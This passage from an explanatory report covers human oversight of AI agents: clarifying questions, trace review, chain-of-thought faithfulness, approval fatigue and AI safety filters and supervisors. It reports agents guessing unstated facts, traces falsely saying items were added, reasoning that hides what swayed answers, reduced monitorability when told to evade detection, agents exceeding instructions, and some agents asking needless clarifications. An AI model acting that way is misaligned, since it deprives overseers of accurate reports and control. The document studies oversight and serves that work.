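Searching for more information often can't supply a missing fact, because the user may be the only one who knows it. Wen and colleagues found that research agents given vague questions searched more broadly and retrieved more new documents. But the agents made no greater use of those documents in their later searches, and their answers still served the user less well.

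Telling a model to ask doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that with instructions alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps. A second model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the gain is

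$$\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{request, reply}) - \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{request})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 60%, the gain is log 6, or about 1.8. A question like "Could you tell me more?" may leave the probability at 10%, for a gain of zero. This is a good way to teach a model to ask useful questions, but it needs training tasks with known answers. It also doesn't reward questions about things the user doesn't know.

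*CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test. An agent that always asked would score 100%, so the researchers also measured how often the agent was right about whether a question was needed. It was right on 83.95% of all the instructions, vague and clear. This is lower than its rate on the vague ones alone, so it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones. Some other methods asked roughly as often but were much worse at judging when to ask.

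Long tasks seem harder. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from the instructions for such tasks and let agents question a simulated user, who was told to supply anything in the original instructions. The agents still did worse than they had with full instructions. A language model classified the faults in their questions, and the most common was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

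Across all the models, agents asked for too little in 26% of such runs, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but a hard task could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

### What a question costs

Every question interrupts the user, and an agent that asks too many may teach her to answer without thinking, much as repeated requests for approval do. Some of the developers in the interviews already wondered at what point guiding an agent becomes more work than doing the task. Let p be the chance that the agent's own guess is wrong, L the damage a wrong guess would do, a the chance that the user can answer correctly, and c the cost of interrupting her. A question is worth asking if

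$$a \times p \times L > c$$

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the company wants the old server deleted, a mistake would cost £1,000, and the user can answer correctly 80% of the time. Asking the user is worth 0.8 × 0.05 × £1,000 = £40, far more than a minute of the user's time. If a mistake would cost only £20 to fix, asking is worth 80p and the agent should go ahead without it. So an agent should ask mainly before steps that are expensive or impossible to undo, even when it is fairly sure.

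Extra questions can also make the work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies clarification in software tasks, warns that they give the model irrelevant or unusable information to process, which can cancel out the benefit of the useful answers. One of its main concerns is whether the user can answer at all. A shop owner can say which customers matter most to her but may not know which version of a programming library her website needs.

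Users can reduce the number of questions an agent asks by answering some in advance. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* points out that the same request may be ambiguous in one context and clear in another. If the company's standing instructions are to keep old servers online for a month, the agent no longer has to ask what "move" means. One developer calls the file of such instructions their most important asset and constantly revises it.

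The timing of questions is harder to get right. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks a question when a tool call fails because information is missing. This is sensible because the failure shows that something is wrong and the agent can say what it needs. If the new database rejected the 300 duplicates, the agent would ask about them. It wouldn't ask about the export of 38 tables, because nothing failed.

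The migration agent could ask before every export whether its account has access to everything, even when nothing seems wrong. Asking takes little effort, and the administrator would have said no. But the company's owner might have said yes because she had never heard of restricted tables. The agent would then have carried on with the same false assumption, which the user had now confirmed.

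## Reading the agent's record of its work

A user who didn't find an assumption in the plan may still find it in the trace once the agent has done the work. For example, the migration agent's trace would include the account it logged in with.

Some parts of a trace are better evidence than others. The harness records commands, tool results and screenshots as they occur, so a tool result shows what the tool returned. But the model writes the comments, summaries and reasoning, and a summary can be wrong in the same way as the closing report.

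### The aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small Microsoft Research studies of how people read such records. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can run code. Its screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

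In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to work on at the same time. One was to find out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Twelve attempts produced an answer, and ten were wrong.

Most often, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too high for one child, the saving over four visits comes out $20 too high. The answer is a single sum of money, so an error of that size doesn't make it look less plausible.

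The agent also had to assume where the family lived. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington state residents, who have to tick a box to claim them, and the agent didn't tick it. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed the opposite, so its assumption seems to have depended on the page's layout.

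The count of ten wrong answers is generous to the agent, because the researchers accepted its default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Ticket prices differed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, such as the average, highest or weekend price.

Participants found the trace long-winded and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer, and some opened the trace only when something in the answer looked unlikely. This saves time, but an estimated ticket price can look plausible, so they would have no reason to check how the agent got it. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted the result anyway.

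Reading the trace closely doesn't always help either, because it can be wrong. In another task, a participant ordered garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The trace listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. The participant could have caught the mistake only by checking the basket.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

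For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of shorter record by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers to nine questions, using each kind of record for three questions. They could also open the full trace.

| Design | What it showed | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
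| Citations | A short text whose phrases link to screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

These differences are weak evidence about the designs. Each design had its own three questions, so the wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. Participants could reply that they had insufficient information, and the first author decided before the analysis where to count that as correct. That reply counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Participants also spent about two minutes longer per question with the specification, which could explain part of its lead.

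When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One explained, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done the same.

A flowchart of the aquarium task might have five boxes: open the website, find the ticket prices, find the price of the passes, multiply by four visits, and subtract. Most people would do it that way. The flowchart could look the same if the agent guessed one of the prices, because it doesn't show how the agent carried out each step. If half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, then seeing a reasonable process lowers the chance that the answer is wrong only from 50% to 47%.

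An overview of the process does help people notice when a whole step is missing. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant saw that the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. Participants also became suspicious when the agent approached a task differently than they would have.

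Evidence could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Checking the evidence this way is a fair test of the criteria the participant had in mind, but a hidden assumption is often one the reader hasn't thought of.

Several participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One liked that it showed what else the agent could have done, whereas citations lead the reader along the path the agent took. But participants also found the specification hard to follow without the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

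### A list of assumptions next to the trace

The third study compared the ordinary Magentic-UI display with a new one that combined the trace and the specification. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the assumptions below. Readers could click on any of these to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each display. The researchers balanced the questions between the displays. Participants had about five minutes per question and could use the web freely.

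| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per question | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
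| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which measures a difference relative to the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy, which was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference comes entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the ordinary display. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

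The increase in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who accepted an answer were less sure when it was wrong (3.6) than when it was correct (5.1). They could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.8 and 4.7).

This result is also fragile, because the interval for the rise from 3.6 to 4.8 barely excludes zero. The interval is based on 22 verdicts from at most 12 people, and the calculation treats the verdicts as independent although some people must have given more than one.

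The green ticks next to the requirements may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant said the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and accepted the result on that basis.

With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from moderately harmful to very helpful. Many participants also redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A working product would need a model to write the lists, and it might miss assumptions that a careful researcher would include. All three studies used employees of one firm and a single agent running on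 models that are now old.

### Showing an assumption and testing it

Listing an assumption makes it visible to the reviewer, but she still needs to test whether it is true.

Some assumptions take more work to test than others. A parent who reads "assumes you don't live in Washington" knows at once whether that is right. To test the assumption about the youth ticket, the parent has to find the price on the aquarium's website. It is harder to test whether the agent consulted every relevant source, because the trace shows only the ones it did consult. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

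A reviewer who relies on a list will catch a false assumption only if the list includes it, she decides to test it, and the test would reveal that it is false. The chance of catching it is therefore

$$P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{tested} \mid \text{listed}) \times P(\text{revealed} \mid \text{tested})$$

If these are 80%, 20% and 90%, their product is about 14%. A perfect list would raise this only to 18%, while doubling the share of listed assumptions that she tests would raise it to 29%. In the third study, participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

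An interface could do some of the testing. The Microsoft researchers suggest having the agent follow several paths and show the range of results. For the aquarium, the agent could calculate the saving with and without the residents' prices. If the passes save money either way, the family can buy them without checking that assumption. Participants also wanted to correct an assumption on the list and have the agent redo the work that depended on it.

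In the migration, a list of assumptions made from the agent's trace might have included "the account can see all tables", which an administrator could have tested before the agent deleted the old server.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can be a good place to look for doubts that an agent doesn't share with the user, as in the test with two flight reservations.

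But the model also writes the reasoning, and may leave out what led to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. The reasoning doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint has influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time.

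*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. A rough keyword count suggested that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who sees only the answer learns much less. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

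*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Tests that look for such mentions can also make the opposite mistake, because a model may mention a hint only to compare it with a finished answer that the hint did not influence. Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous when people rely on the reasoning.

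This can also happen without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from six developers 4,834 pairs of questions, each pair made up of a question and its reverse. For comparison, they also tested a pretrained model that had no further training. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 63% of its answers. In a published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

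Each argument seems plausible by itself, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing the two. By a strict criterion, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models leaned towards yes or no before they started to reason. They concede that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls.

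Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect problems by reading its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The finding comes largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

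Better monitorability also wouldn't reveal an assumption the agent never considered, such as the migration agent's assumption about its account, because even faithful reasoning includes only what influenced the decision. Doubts in the reasoning are therefore worth following up, but their absence isn't evidence that the assumptions are true.

### Tying claims to evidence

A reviewer could instead ask what supports each claim in the agent's report. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built this question into OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Their software makes the agent stop for up to three reviews:

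- Before it carries out a plan, the agent checks whether the request leaves open a choice that could substantially affect the work. If so, it asks the user.
- Before it reports, it checks whether it has changed the method, the data or the tests along the way, and whether the user needs to know or approve.
- It then checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

The agent has to inspect the relevant code, data and records before it completes a review, and a summary or a passed test isn't enough. If the evidence doesn't fully support a claim, the agent should run more tests or weaken the claim.

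Sun and colleagues tried this on five research tasks based on publicly documented failures. In one, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. One setting gave 70% accuracy and found every positive case, while the other gave 80% accuracy but found only a third of the positive cases. Without the reviews, the agent chose the more accurate setting and explained this preference only in its final message. With them, it asked the user before choosing, and the user picked the same setting.

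In another task, a classifier got 86 of 120 test cases right, and a new version trained on 80 extra examples got 90. The agent recommended the new version when it worked without the reviews. With the reviews, it traced the extra examples to their source and found that eight were slightly altered copies of test cases. It told the user and kept the original.

In a third task, the agents had to check whether a program could connect to an outside service. All four connection tests passed, but they used a stored response and never contacted the service. The agent without reviews reported that the connection worked, while the agent with reviews reported that it was still unverified. The agent with reviews didn't make a real request, so the user knew about the untested assumption but still had to test it.

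The other two tasks had similar results. In both, the agent with reviews noticed that a comparison between two methods was flawed and told the user. In one, it also corrected the flaw and reran the experiment.

These cases show how the method is meant to work, but they are poor evidence of how often it works. Codex did each task once with the reviews and once without, but an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. The researchers also chose tasks that they knew contained a problem, so the cases can't show how often the reviews would raise needless questions.

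In the final review of the migration, the agent would have to say what shows that the export is complete. A careful agent would report that it had copied "all 38 tables visible to this account", which might remind an administrator that the account can't see the other two. A less careful agent would accept its own list of tables as proof.

### Picking out what the user should see

A long task contains hundreds of decisions, so someone or something has to pick the few that a user should check. Sun and colleagues tested whether eight language models could do this for software projects. Each model worked once from the original material and once from a version organised by a simple program. To organise the record of a session, the program puts each request next to the agent's actions and response and links every item to its place in the original, without evaluating any of it.

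The benchmark has three parts with 100 cases each. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model identified the decisions or changes. Two other language models assigned the scores.

| What the model had to find | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the code that the task description leaves open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Changes to the code that contradict the description but pass the existing tests | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
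| The decision in a real session that the user later objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The first part comes closest to the problem of hidden assumptions. Sun and colleagues deleted conditions from the descriptions of finished projects, and the models had to work out from the code which choices the descriptions no longer specified. For example, a missing rule about how to score unanswered questions can reverse a ranking. Organising the material helped seven of the eight models on this part, but the best one scored only 0.56.

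The third part uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user complained. Sun and colleagues found that longer records made these cases harder. For three of the models, the share of cases in which a model cited at least one relevant piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the original records to 42% in the longest. With organised records, the figure for the longest third was about 11 points higher than with the original ones.

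Giving the models more evidence wouldn't have prevented most of their failures. When the same three models failed on the real sessions using the organised records, they always had the relevant evidence. The same was true of about three-quarters or more of the failures in the first part of the benchmark. Like the people who read Magentic-UI's traces, the models often had the information but failed to interpret it correctly.

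A useful monitor must also avoid false alarms. In a separate test with the three models, half of the 100 sessions contained a decision the user should have been told about. Each cell gives the result for the original record and then for the organised one.

| Model | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% | 0.02 → 0.10 |
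| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% | 0.10 → 0.38 |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught the most decisions, mainly because it flagged nearly everything, much like the stricter model reviewers in BOBA-Bench. GLM-5.3 with organised records was best at judging what to flag, but it still missed almost half of them.

Sun and colleagues didn't test whether these warnings help people make better decisions. A user of GPT-5.6 Luna would get a warning in more than four out of five sessions that didn't need one, and might well stop reading them.

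## Human approval while the agent works

A warning about a finished session comes too late if the agent has already deleted the old server. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve the agent's actions as it works, or can stop them, and so has a chance to object before the damage happens.

The strictest form requires approval of every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as the coding agent's default at the time. Users had to approve every command and file change, so they couldn't start a large task and leave it to run.

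Another form of approval applies only to risky actions. In auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. A separate language model checks most other actions, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere. It blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request, and the agent then looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

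A person can also watch the agent and stop it when something looks wrong. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the fruit fly laboratory, a researcher checked one analysis with a plot of the left and right leg positions. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines had risen and fallen together, something would already have gone wrong. But the plot might not reveal the one-frame label shift described earlier.

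### Approving every step of the migration

Suppose the company's owner has to approve each action in the database migration. Like someone labelling the steps for training, she has good reason to say yes each time, because each action is part of the job and the one before it finished without an error. She is never asked whether the agent's account can see every table, because her approval is required only for actions, and this is an assumption.

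If the agent asked only about risky actions, the owner would probably see just the request to delete the original. Anthropic's filter might block this action with good reason, because it treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it would stop an agent from deleting a project's shared branches after a request to "clean up old branches", because the user may have meant only the local ones. "Move" is similarly vague. But the owner can confirm that she wants the old server gone without learning about the missing tables.

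The filter can't flag that problem either. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so it doesn't receive the list of 38 tables. Anthropic leaves out the results to protect the filter from malicious instructions in files and web pages. It also leaves out the agent's comments so that the agent can't persuade the filter to allow an action.

### Approval fatigue

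People who face a long series of requests may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%.

Reviewers can have a high approval rate without being careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything, although many of those rejections may just be requests for changes.

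A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If they refused harmless commands as often as real users refuse commands in general (3%), their Youden's J (the refusal rate for dangerous commands minus the rate for harmless ones) was about 0.11, not much better than the 0 scored by a rule that ignores what the command does.

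Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one such command, so these figures compare different people, but one would expect fatigue to cause a fall of that size.

Reviewers also struggle to stay vigilant when errors are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 20 seconds, a reviewer spends about five and a half hours checking for every dangerous command she finds. Nearly every check finds nothing wrong, which gives her more reason to think that checking is unnecessary.

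Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. The planted commands were also dangerous in themselves, so a reviewer could recognise one without knowing the project, whereas deleting the old server is a mistake only if the copy is incomplete. The testers' 13.6% and the filter's 89% therefore don't measure how well either would catch a false assumption.

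The filter did somewhat worse on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17%, or about nine, in Anthropic's earlier test. In most of the misses the company examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences between users or tasks.

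Many people have decided not to review commands at all. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### How supervision wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that fatigue is part of a larger problem, in which supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The paper draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

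One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions with too little scrutiny. It can affect even a rested person on the first request of the day, because a system that is usually right gives her a reason to stop looking for her own evidence. Seeing the system's answer first also makes her more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring.

Warning reviewers that an AI produced the work may do little if they can't follow it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex.

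Another danger is that operators lose skill, an idea Mitchell and colleagues take from Lisanne Bainbridge. In 1983 she called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice and lose track of what a machine is doing as it takes over more of the work, yet still have to step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong.

In the migration, an administrator who has moved databases by hand may remember that ordinary accounts can't see two of the tables. If agents do every migration for the next five years, her successor may never learn this.

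The evidence is weaker for lasting loss of skill than for fatigue. Much of it comes from people who use AI for other work, such as writing essays, and some comes from personal accounts posted online. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study of developers who judged code by the agent's plan, so those two works aren't independent support for the argument.

A person can also be responsible for an agent but lack the information to supervise it. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. The company's owner would be a moral crumple zone, because the record would show that she approved the deletion. Passi and Singh also found that the developers of the agents they observed focused on giving users ways to intervene. A confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of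 what the agent has done.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers could also end up training agents on tired users' quick approvals, which would reward agents for work that is easy to approve. They present this only as a possibility, but Wen and colleagues' experiments with hurried reviewers make it plausible.

To keep people thinking, Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At important moments, the interface could also ask users what evidence would change their mind, or what assumption their approval depends on. Employers could have staff regularly do the work without AI, and could plant known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

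There is only weak evidence so far that asking users to identify assumptions helps. In the plan review experiment described earlier, people who did this didn't do significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed". Asking users to record their own view first may work better for hidden assumptions, because they have to write down what they know before the agent's account can influence them.

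One objection to the whole argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Many Claude Code users seem to have adapted by turning off the approval prompts.

### How people review agents' code

Many software projects require approval later, before they accept a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) has a main sample of 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI agents. The remaining 16% had some recorded human participation.

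Within the same projects, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those written by humans. This comparison doesn't support the conclusion that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny. The records leave out anyone who read the code and approved it without a comment, so the true rates are probably higher for both.

The kind of participation did differ. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans' had comments only from people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Such an instruction shows that a person was involved, but not that they had evaluated the code. Even what Duma and colleagues classed as human review includes brief comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

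Developers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves instead of relying on tests.

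These are people's own reports of what they do, and the behaviour of Anthropic's testers shows that practice can fall far short of such reports when requests keep coming. But a pull request gives a reviewer more time and context than a prompt in the middle of a task. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations, found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that they were more careful or that the code needed more work.

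### An AI supervisor with one chance to step in

Another AI could do some of the monitoring. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether an AI supervisor can prevent a failure by stepping in before an irreversible action. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy and sometimes a memo, with an innocuous title, that changes the promised dates because of a strike. An agent that doesn't read the memo assumes the original dates still apply.

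The supervisor followed a recorded run and saw the next action before every refund, cancellation, email, stock change and final declaration that the task was complete. It could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with another. It didn't know whether the run would fail. After an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment, carried out the new action and had the same agent finish the task five times. They did the same with the agent's original action. The effect of the intervention is

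$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{supervisor's action}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent's own action})$$

Without the subtraction, the supervisor would get credit when the agent simply did better on a second try. The researchers used 62 runs in which the agent reliably failed and 25 in which it reliably succeeded. The values of J below follow from their counts.

| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs | Youden's J | Effect on failing runs |
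|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 0.87 | +45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 0.88 | +43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 0.94 | +35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 0.68 | +32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 0.88 | +30.6 points |

These supervisors distinguished good runs from bad ones far better than the code-reviewing models in BOBA-Bench, whose highest J was 0.15. But the tasks differ a lot. The shop's rules are written down, the agents were small models that kept making the same mistakes, and a supervisor had an average of 17 chances per run to notice a problem.

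Noticing that a run was going wrong often wasn't enough to prevent its failure. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in on every failing run but helped the least. In 81% of those interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. It also tended to step in early, so the agent still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake. When the researchers showed Sol the same runs afterwards and told it that the runs had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, so being able to explain a failure in hindsight did not mean that Sol could prevent it during the run.

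Needless interventions did almost no harm. On the successful runs, they changed the success rate by 0 to +0.8 points, mostly because the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email itself and the agent still completed the task. This matters because most real runs succeed. If 50 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would step in on about 48 of them and on 76 of the 950 good ones, so about three in five interventions would be needless. That does little harm if the supervisor only replaces an action, but calling a person each time would soon cause the fatigue that the supervisor was meant to relieve.

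The experiment covers one simulated business and only 25 successful runs. Eighteen of those runs came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in theory have used that agent's style to tell successes from failures. The researchers found no sign of this when they added successful runs from the other agents.

The agents in the shop could also find the facts they needed with their own tools, so a supervisor could replace a refund with an instruction to open the memo, which tests the assumption directly. In the migration, a supervisor limited to the agent's account could replace the deletion with another check of the tables, but that check would show the same 38.

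### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The people responsible must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

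An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones the duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Why keep a person in the loop

Human approval can add to even a good filter, though Anthropic's figures could suggest otherwise, because some questions have answers that only the user knows. In one of the company's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. No filter can work out from the command which job the user meant, but the user can quickly say. Some of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch mistakes of this kind.

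Human approval also makes someone answerable for the result. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written ones. They wanted someone who could vouch for the code and maintain it later. That is reasonable provided the person has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse, since otherwise their approval only determines who gets the blame.

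Finally, approval can be worth having before an irreversible action even if the approver misses most problems. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the copy is incomplete and that deleting the original would then cost the company £20,000. A reviewer who catches such a problem only 13.6% of the time still saves an average of

$$0.136 \times 0.05 \times £20{,}000 = £136$$

for perhaps a minute's work. As with an agent's questions, the benefit depends largely on how much a mistake would cost.

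This is a good argument for asking people less often and about more important things. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews another developer's pull request, he checks each review before it goes out. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

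Who approves the request also matters. The company's owner could study the request to delete the old server for an hour and still have no reason to refuse. The administrator would have a reason if she had written down how many tables she expected and then saw a different number in the agent's report.
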